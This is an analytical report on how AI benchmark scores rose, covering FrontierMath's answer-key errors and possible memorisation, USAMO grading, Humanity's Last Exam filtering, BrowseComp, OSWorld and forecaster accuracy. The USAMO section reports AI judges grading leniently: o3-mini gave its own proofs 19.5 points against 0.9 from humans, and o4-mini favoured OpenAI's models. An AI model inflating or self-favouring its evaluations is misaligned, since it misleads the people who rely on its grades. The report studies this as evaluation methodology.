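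Epoch said the gap between the two scores might be due to OpenAI using a stronger harness, more test-time compute or different problems. OpenAI ran o3 on a November 2024 set of 180 problems, and Epoch used a February 2025 set of 290. Epoch also tested the released o3, which was smaller than the preview OpenAI had tested.

The choice of problems can't explain most of the gap. The released o3 solved about 29 of Epoch's 290 problems. Even if OpenAI's 180 problems all came from Epoch's set and included those 29, it would have scored only 16% on them.

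The results for o3-mini suggest that its score depended heavily on how it was run. OpenAI reported over 32% on the day it released the model, while Epoch got 11%. Access to Python alone doesn't explain the gap, because Epoch's harness provides it too. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former olympiad medallist, relays a comment from Glazer that OpenAI's runs used far longer reasoning than customers could get, and that the model was often good at using the extra time to catch its own mistakes. The essay also says o3-mini scored 20% with eight ordinary tries at each problem, which is lower than OpenAI's score from one long run with tools.

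A commenter on the essay suspected that OpenAI had tested a better internal version of o3-mini. If so, the 21-point gap isn't all due to compute and harness. The smaller released model, the harness and the compute probably all contributed to the gap for o3, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each did.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had the statements and solutions for all but 50 problems, and would get only the statements for those. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known that OpenAI was funding the work. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the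 arrangement, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. Those problems weren't ready in December 2024. Epoch has since compared later OpenAI models' performance on such problems with their performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

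| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro, best of two runs | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

A model that had memorised solutions should do better in the first column of scores. Only the middle row shows this, and Epoch found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps was statistically significant. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence against memorisation. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 15 points, so the true advantage could be as large as 25 points. OpenAI also has the statements of those 53 problems and could work out the answers itself. It has neither the statements nor the solutions of the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.4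 Pro's 55% on those problems is therefore the best evidence in the table that leaked answers didn't cause the rise.

### Whether anything pointed to o3

Before o3, FrontierMath was of little use to forecasters. A score of 2% on 180 problems is three or four right answers, too few to show whether one model is better than the last. The benchmark gave no partial credit, and measuring the probability a model assigned to the correct answer wouldn't have helped much, because a seventy-digit answer stays very improbable until the model has done the calculation.

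Around the time of the o3 announcement, Glazer reported that about 40% of the problems models had solved were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. These figures are shares of the solved problems and don't give the success rate within each tier, so they are a poor basis for extrapolating progress from easy problems to hard ones. The gap between tiers also depended on who ran the test. In OpenAI's run, o3-mini solved more than 28% of Tier 3, not far below its overall score of 32%. When Epoch ran the model at medium effort, it did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. A low score on Tier 3 was therefore weak evidence that those problems were beyond the model.

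Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) also reports that, in Epoch's usual harness, GPT-5 scored 25% with a limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with a limit of a million. GPT-5 had hit the lower limit on only 3% of the problems, so part of the four-point gain may be chance. In 2025, someone could reasonably have concluded from this result that compute wasn't limiting models' scores.

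That conclusion would have been right for GPT-5 but wrong for its successors. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to ten million tokens per attempt on 12 FrontierMath problems. Going from one million to ten million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 points. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. The average is imprecise, with a reported spread of 11.0 points either way, and a single problem is worth more than eight points. But a similar difference between generations could apply to o3. Even if the models that scored under 2% at launch would have gained almost nothing from more tokens, o3 could still have gained a lot, because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length. Testing those earlier models with more compute can't rule that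 out.

Nobody could have used these measurements to anticipate o3, because they all came during or after its announcement. The better clue came from another test, ARC-AGI, where Greenblatt had shown six months earlier that GPT-4o could find many more right answers with thousands of attempts and a way to check them.

### Repeated attempts and the scores that followed

In October 2025, Epoch ran GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

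| Attempts | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | |

Lucky guesses can't have added much to the scores, because the answers are so long. Each doubling of the number of attempts helped less than the one before, and Epoch guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, however many attempts it had. To check this, Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

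Epoch then pooled all 127 of its runs from various models. Together, they had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. Epoch guessed that the same models would stay below 70% however many times it ran them. Most of the solved problems were solved in more than one group of runs, but ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other system had. Web search probably helped, since some problems require adapting obscure results.

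The pooled figure was a good guide to the next model's performance. Five months later, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in one run, solving about 145 problems. Earlier models had solved 165 between them, so most of its improvement could have come from solving those same problems more reliably.

The same measure gave less advance notice of later scores on Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, models had solved nine of its 48 private problems at least once by October 2025, or 19%. Gemini 3 Pro matched that percentage by itself in November. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems. No model had solved at least seven of those by October, even excluding the two problems Epoch had re-marked in January.

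For one of the 18, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint. Epoch allows this because the test is meant to include finding and using published mathematics.

### Tier 4: from 6% to 97.6%

| Date | Model | Version of the test | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 1 | 6.3% |
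| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 19% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 1 | about 35% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 | about 72.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97.6% |

o4-mini's score is three problems out of 48, and most other leading models scored zero at the time, according to AI World. The scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

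The biggest increase in the table came from correcting the test, which raised GPT-5.5's score by about 37 points without any change to the model. On the new version, GPT-5.5 scored about 16 points below Claude Fable 5. Comparing GPT-5.5's 35% on the old version with Claude Fable 5's 88% on the new one would instead suggest a rise of 53 points within a few months.

### How 7% became 42%

At launch, Epoch's team had checked random samples of problems and found an error rate of around 5%, according to The Decoder. In October 2025, Epoch put the original rate at 7% and said it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

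The public samples gave an early sign that this was too low. In early 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that one sample problem made no sense as written because of a mistake in a definition. The mistake took five minutes to spot, and the problem had been public for four months. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that the formula was wrong, but thought models could tell what he meant. Epoch later found a mistake in another public sample. Several models had solved that problem as written but were marked wrong because the answer key was for the version its author had intended.

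In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Every model's score rose, while the models' ranking stayed broadly similar (Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). This makes sense if the errors made every model lose points on the same problems.

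GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose by about as much as the corrections could explain. It solved about 17 of the 48 private problems on version 1 and about 30 of the remaining 41 on version 2, a gain of about 13, while Epoch had corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.5 would have had to solve nearly all of the corrected problems, and perhaps one or two others that it had missed by chance. Changes in the settings could also account for some of the difference.

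### What a faulty key does to a score

Epoch's counts allow a rough estimate of how much the errors distorted the rise. This is an inference, and it needs three assumptions:

1. Models never got a point on a faulty problem.
2. The smaller set that Epoch used at launch had the same share of faulty problems as the final one.
3. The faulty problems, once corrected, are about as hard as the rest.

If 42% of the problems are faulty and models never get a point on them, the highest possible score is 58%. A model's score on the sound problems is its published score divided by 0.58:

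2% ÷ 0.58 ≈ 3.5%.

The best models at launch would therefore have scored at most about 3.5% on a test without errors. That is still near zero, so the errors can't explain why scores started so low.

The third assumption matters because a launch model could, in principle, have solved every faulty problem and lost all those points, which would put its true score at 44%. But it would be very strange for a model to solve nearly all the faulty problems and almost none of the sound ones. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 roughly doubled, which suggests that the corrected problems may have been somewhat easier than the others. The same doubling would raise a score of 2% to only 4%.

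The errors make a big difference to how mid-range scores should be interpreted. The ceiling for Tiers 1 to 3 alone is 57%, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% corresponds to about 87% of the sound problems. The model may have been close to the highest possible score, though a reader in March 2026 would have thought it had solved only half the problems.

The errors can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. The next table gives the average monthly gain on the logit scale for Epoch's tests of the best launch model, the released o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. To keep the token limits similar, it uses GPT-5's score of 25% to compare it with o3 and its score of 29% to compare it with GPT-5.4 Pro.

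| Period | Published scores | Scores on sound problems only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 to April 2025 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| April to August 2025 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| August 2025 to March 2026 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Progress slows by more than half in the published scores, but most of the slowdown disappears after the adjustment. These rates are rough, because the launch score was reported only as under 2% and GPT-5.4 Pro is a more expensive kind of model than GPT-5. The direction is clear, though, because a ceiling of 57% barely affects a score of 2% but holds down a score of 50% considerably.

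The ceiling also affects how to interpret Epoch's October 2025 experiments. By then, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems at least once. Between 162 and 172 of the 290 were sound, depending on how many of the ten public samples were faulty. If models never got points on faulty problems, they had already solved nearly every sound one. Almost all of the 125 unsolved problems would then have been faulty, including most or all of the ten that GPT-5 failed 100 more times each. Epoch took those failures as evidence that GPT-5 was near its limit, but if a problem's answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong on every attempt.

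That result would mean that the models of October 2025 had solved almost every sound problem in Tier 3, which would be surprising. They probably got points on some faulty problems too, perhaps by guessing what the author meant, as the mathematician behind the faulty sample suggested. If so, the real ceiling was higher than 57%, and the adjusted scores are somewhat too high. Either way, Epoch had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems when it estimated that about 20% were sound but out of reach. Having four times as many errors leaves little room for sound problems that the models couldn't solve.

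### Problems without known answers

The Tier 4 scores don't justify his conclusion that AI can now solve a well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time, because the problem writers chose questions that they could already answer and whose answer was a single number. Models do worse on open problems, but they are improving there too. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the open problems in Epoch's collection. By the autumn, 10 of the 49 problems then in the collection had solutions, five of them by AI alone.

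Epoch has also made a harder test with Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 open problems from the collection of questions posed by Paul Erdős. For each problem, a model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved two problems, a score of 3%. This is another near-zero score under all-or-nothing marking, but a wrong answer key can't be the cause this time, because the computer checks the proof.

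## Other tests that rose, and one that climbed gradually

Graders award up to seven points per problem for olympiad proofs, so olympiad scores, unlike FrontierMath scores, can show whether models were getting closer before they succeeded. Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp help explain why scores on hard tests start so low. OSWorld, which tests computer use, is a useful comparison because its best scores climbed more steadily.

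### Olympiad proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a two-day contest for high-school students with six proof problems. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing reasoning models on the 2025 problems within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Two judges with olympiad experience marked each proof and gave partial credit for significant progress.

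The first six models all scored below 5%. Petrov and colleagues later added five more models, four of which scored between 19% and 30% on the same problems. The table shows average points for most of the models.

| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Other four problems (of 28) | Total (of 42) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 (2%) |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 (3%) |
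| Claude 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 (4%) |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 (5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 (5%) |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 (19%) |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 (22%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.3 (25%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 12.6 (30%) |

Partial credit for incomplete proofs doesn't seem to have risen before models began writing complete ones. The seven weakest models wrote 168 solutions, and only one, by Grok 3, was perfect. These models averaged 3.6% with partial credit and would have averaged 0.6% under all-or-nothing marking. OpenAI's o3-mini came out after o1-pro but scored slightly lower, so OpenAI's scores didn't improve until o3 and o4-mini. A single update took DeepSeek-R1 from half a point on Problem 1 to a perfect proof on all four attempts.

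The weak models' scores gave a hint about which problems models would solve next. Nearly two thirds of the weak models' points came from Problem 1, and the first DeepSeek-R1 was the only weak model to score any points on Problem 4. But Petrov and colleagues describe these as the two easiest problems, so a mathematician could have made the same guess without testing any models.

Scores stayed flat partly because a proof built on the wrong idea earns almost nothing, however well the model carries it out. The judges found that models often tried the same wrong approach on all four attempts, so a few more attempts probably wouldn't have helped much. The same models did very well in contests that grade only the final answer, which shows they already had some of the skills a proof requires.

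The comparison between the weak and strong models has two flaws. The judges could sometimes tell which of the later models had written a proof, and three of the four high scorers became available only after the problems were public, so they could have seen solutions in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before then, so its 25% is the best evidence that the rise was real.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models scored 35 of 42 points, solving five problems perfectly and getting no points on the sixth. The publicly available models that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the same olympiad all scored below 40%, so tests of public models understated what the leading companies' models could already do.

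By March 2026, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.4 had scored 95.24% (40 of 42 points) on the new USAMO. According to Enterprise DNA, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 47%. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich that tests models on new contests, ran this evaluation and used three AI models instead of people as judges.

That change matters because AI judges had marked far too leniently the year before. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini mark the 2025 proofs, it gave its own work 19.5 points, while human graders gave it 0.9. o4-mini was more accurate but favoured proofs by OpenAI's models. A panel of three newer models should be better than either, and its scores clearly separated the models tested. Still, some of the rise from 2025 to 2026 could come from more lenient marking.

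### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from algebra to Biblical Hebrew. Each is multiple choice or has a short, exact answer. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.0% for OpenAI's o1. o3-mini reached 13.4% on the questions without images. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. The early models had no tools, so some of the increase comes from tool use.

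The starting scores were low partly because the organisers had selected questions that models failed. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. Before they could submit a question, the organisers' software tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Every model had to get the question wrong, except that one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for luck. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers.

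A made-up example shows how much this can lower a score. Suppose contributors draft 1,000 questions, and a model always gets 300 right, gets another 200 right half the time, and never gets the remaining 500. It would score 40% on the full set. The organisers test it once on each question and keep only the ones it fails, which leaves about 100 of the uncertain questions and all 500 that it never gets right. When they test the same model again, it gets about 50 of these 600 right, or about 8%.

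In general, if *p* is the model's chance of getting a question right, its expected score after the filter is

average of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ average of (1 − *p*),

with both averages taken over all the drafts. Questions the model always gets right contribute nothing to the top, and neither do those it always gets wrong. Its remaining score comes entirely from questions on which it is inconsistent. Phan and colleagues say much the same about their own results, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

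The filter also gives an advantage to models that the organisers didn't use in it. A new model that was no better than the old ones, but had different weaknesses, would get some of the surviving questions right and appear better. The early results suggest this advantage was small, since xAI's Grok 2 wasn't part of the filter and scored only 3.0%, about the same as GPT-4o.

o3-mini wasn't part of the filter either, and its results by subject are a better sign of real progress. On the questions without images, it scored 18.6% in mathematics, against 7.4% for o1, but only 5.2% in the humanities, against 8.8%. If its lead came mainly from the filter, one would expect it to be ahead in the humanities too. The breakdown suggests that better mathematical reasoning was already raising scores while the overall result was still low.

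SWE-bench also started near zero, even though its tasks weren't filtered to keep only those that models failed.

### Confident answers and disputed ones

Phan and colleagues also prompted each model for its confidence in its answers. Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so a model with 90% stated confidence on every answer and 5% accuracy has an error of 85 points. The models' errors ranged from 73 to 89 points.

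The lower calibration errors of better models may not be a second signal of progress, because accuracy and calibration error added up to between 88 and 94 for every model except DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | 92.6 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (questions without images) | 8.5 | 73 | 81.5 |
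| o3-mini (questions without images) | 13.4 | 80 | 93.4 |

That is roughly what would happen if the models always reported about 90% confidence. The error then falls by a point whenever accuracy rises by a point, so a forecaster learns almost nothing new from measuring it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also points out that a model could get every answer wrong and have no calibration error if it reported 0% confidence each time.

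The answer key also has problems. Reviewers didn't have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. In a later audit of 200 questions, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the answers. The organisers had already removed or revised the kinds of questions that caused trouble in an earlier round. The rate was about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one expert's disagreement was enough to count an answer as disputed.

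The filter makes this worse, because models nearly always "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. If 50 of the 1,000 drafts in the example had wrong answers, all 50 would remain after filtering, and their share would rise from 5% to 8%. A stricter filter would raise their share further.

If every disputed answer were wrong and models never gave the same wrong answer, the highest possible score would be 84.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% would mean it got 88% of the sound questions right. The true ceiling is probably higher, since experts can disagree with a correct answer. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, also notes that some errors are only in the written explanations, which don't affect the score.

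### BrowseComp

OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025 to test whether AI systems can find obscure facts on the web. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), its makers included questions only after confirming that they couldn't be answered by ChatGPT, with or without browsing, or by an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent that searches the web and writes reports.

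OpenAI's own systems ranged from near zero to about half at launch.

| System | Can browse | Trained to reason at length | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | No | No | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o with browsing | Yes | No | 1.9% |
| o1 | No | Yes | 9.9% |
| Deep Research | Yes | Yes | 51.5% |

Browsing alone raised GPT-4o's score from 0.6% to 1.9%. With neither model browsing, o1 scored about nine points higher than GPT-4o, presumably because it could work out likely answers from what it had learned in training. Adding the two gains to GPT-4o's original score in percentage points gives only about 11%. Adding them on the logit scale, where the gains are 1.2 for browsing and 2.9 for reasoning, gives about 26%.

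The estimate and Deep Research's score differ by about 25 points. OpenAI had trained Deep Research on this kind of task, which may explain much of the difference. Browsing may also help a reasoning model more than it helped GPT-4o, since a model that can plan a search and detect when it has gone wrong can make better use of each page. These four results aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

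OpenAI also had Deep Research try each question 64 times and used several methods to pick one answer, which improved accuracy by 15% to 25% over a single attempt. The best method was to choose the answer the model was most confident in, which, unlike pass@64, doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. So confidence can help compare a model's answers even when the model is far too confident overall.

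BrowseComp's low scores and its high one date from the same time. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9%, but OpenAI's Deep Research, on sale since February, could already solve about half of it.

### OSWorld's steadier climb

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has models control a real Linux computer to complete 369 everyday tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A script checks the state of the computer at the end and can give partial credit for some tasks. The best model, GPT-4, scored 12.24%, and computer science students who hadn't seen the tasks scored 72.36%.

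| Date | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 61% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6% |

LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended* gives the score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another LLM Stats page gives the score for Claude Opus 4.6, and AIgazine gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steel.dev lists Claude Mythos Preview at 79.6%, and at 85.4% after Anthropic revised its harness.

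OSWorld scores rose steadily partly because they started above zero, but also because progress was slower than on SWE-bench Lite or ARC-AGI-2. On the logit scale, OSWorld scores rose by an average of 0.14 a month over these two years. SWE-bench Lite scores rose by about 0.3 a month between October 2023 and August 2024, and ARC-AGI-2 scores by 0.5 to 0.6 a month in 2025 and early 2026.

The tasks also vary widely in difficulty. GPT-4o solved 42% of the operating-system tasks in its best setup, while no model solved more than 8% of the tasks that involved several applications. When difficulties are spread this widely, scores rise steadily as models steadily improve, as the item response example showed. Xie and colleagues took their tasks from forums, tutorials and older benchmarks, and didn't remove those that models could already do.

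Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% a model can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and Python scripts. Improvements in coding therefore raised OSWorld scores even when a model hadn't improved at using a mouse.

The starting score of 12% makes the early models look more capable than they were. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and a model gets full credit for saying so. An agent that declared every task impossible would have scored 8.1%, higher than the scores of 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested. Without those 30 tasks, GPT-4's score would be between 4.5% and 13.3%, depending on how many of the impossible tasks it got right.

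The test also kept changing. In July 2025, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced fixes for more than 300 reported issues, including websites that had changed or blocked automated visitors. Epoch AI reports that the maintainers have since changed another 10% of the instructions, about 10% of tasks depend on live websites, and about 10% still have serious errors. Some of the apparent progress must come from the repairs, though nobody has measured how much.

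Individual models' scores were much less steady than the best score. Claude 3 Opus scored between 2.4% and 6.7% in the original tests, depending on the screen input it received, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% in July 2025, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. These scores aren't comparable enough to show a sudden rise like those in the earlier sections, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a repaired version of the test with up to 100 steps per task, while Claude 3 Opus had only 15. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that even the best agents take significantly more steps than people do, so a higher limit helps.

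The harness made an even bigger difference. In XLANG Lab's July 2025 tests, o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% by itself, depending on how many steps it had, and 56.0% inside a harness called Agent S2.5. Another agent system, CoACT-1, reached 60.76%, about what Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored three months later. As with Poetiq's software on ARC-AGI-2, the best score with a harness was a good estimate of what a model would soon score with less help.

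*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), also from XLANG Lab, has 108 much longer tasks, which take people a median of 1.6 hours each, compared with about two minutes in the original. Scores started low again. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on the repaired original, completed only 20.6% of the new tasks.

The new version also has an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the partial credit. On the tasks it didn't finish, it averaged about 43%. For the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high. This is much more partial progress than the weak models made on the USAMO, perhaps because an agent can get many parts of an office task right even after making a mistake elsewhere.

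Grading an agent's steps doesn't always give a higher score than grading its result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and used AI judges to check whether agents achieved them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on ordinary OSWorld, probably because agents sometimes reach the right result while skipping some subgoals, for example by running a script instead of clicking through menus.

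It isn't clear yet whether the high partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 came before a rise in completed tasks. Two months after the benchmark's release, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported 73% for Sai, an agent made by Simular, and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The article calls Sai's result a success rate, but the official leaderboard lists both completed tasks and partial credit, as Epoch AI explains. If the 73% refers to completed tasks, the best score more than tripled in two months, after models had already earned partial credit for much of the work. If it refers to partial credit, the best score rose only from 54.8% to 73%.

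## What forecasters and trend models expected before the rises

People who knew FrontierMath well expected scores to rise, but not within weeks. Before OpenAI announced the o3 preview, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI predicted that the best score by the end of 2025 would be 25%, with an 80% range of 14% to 60%. OpenAI reported a score of 25.2% for the preview a year before that date. The forecast looks much more accurate when judged by Epoch's own tests, in which no model reached 25% until GPT-5 in August 2025 and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%, well inside the range.

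### Forecasts on either side of o3

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, surveyed people on the best scores that AI systems would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Of the 421 people who answered, many did so before OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reported that o3 immediately passed this earlier group's median forecast for FrontierMath, with a year to go.

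According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast before o3 was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median forecast after it was about 10 points too high. The two medians were therefore somewhere near 11% and 50%.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
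| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it combined two groups whose errors happened to offset each other. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after. As a group, the earlier forecasters were far too low, and the later ones were somewhat too high.

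Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they weren't sceptical about AI. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, registered predictions on 13 December, a week before o3 was announced. Cotra later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that these had been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. The FrontierMath prediction was too low, and FrontierMath was the only one of the benchmarks where scores had started near zero.

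The Cybench forecasts were off at least partly because the survey understated the best score so far. It gave 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, a result Binksmith and colleagues didn't know about. Some respondents also assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and predicted near saturation. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, also overestimated the gain. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

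Faulty problems make these forecasts harder to grade. Epoch's reviewer had written in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50% by December, and afterwards blamed the error partly on reading too much into o3. But if models got no points on the faulty problems that Epoch later found in Tiers 1 to 3, a score of 40.7% on all the problems was equivalent to about 71% on the sound ones. In that case, forecasters who answered after o3 may have been wrong mainly about the test, while those who answered before it were even further off about the models than the original scores suggested.

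AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise from medium to high during 2025, and the median respondent gave a 30% chance. Many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help in these areas. Epoch AI counts the rise as having happened, although OpenAI had replaced its rating system by then.

### A market and a corrected answer key

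AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, with answers due by 25 January. One question asked for the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 by the end of the year, and Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, opened a matching market. The prices on 9 May 2026 come from Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*:

| Best Tier 4 score by the end of 2026 | Probability on 23 February | Probability on 9 May |
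| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50% | 16% | 12% |
| 50% to 60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60% to 70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70% to 80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80% to 90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

Between the two dates, GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 38%, but the estimated chance of a score of 90% or more did not change. On 11 May, two days after the second snapshot, Epoch AI announced its review of FrontierMath's errors, and it released the corrected version on 12 June. On 16 June, traders in a separate Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI*, put the chance of a Tier 4 score of at least 80% at 98.9%, up from 16% in May. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September.

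Flaws in the answer key may account for most of the 4% forecast's error. Only 31 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems were sound. A model that solved 97.6% of those and none of the rest would have scored about 61% on the old version, within the range traders thought most likely. The market's rules allowed for an updated test of "comparable difficulty", so traders could in principle have priced in a correction. The market was also small.

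### One ability number from many tests

Statistical forecasts try to get around the lack of information in a single hard benchmark by borrowing from easier ones. The general recipe is:

1. Put the scores of many models on many benchmarks into one table.
2. Give each model a single ability number that accounts for as much of the table as possible.
3. Take the models that have a score on the target benchmark and fit an S-shaped curve relating ability to score.
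4. Estimate the ability of a future model, usually by extending the trend over time, and read its score off the curve.

The second step works because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 models on eight common benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first combination explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%.

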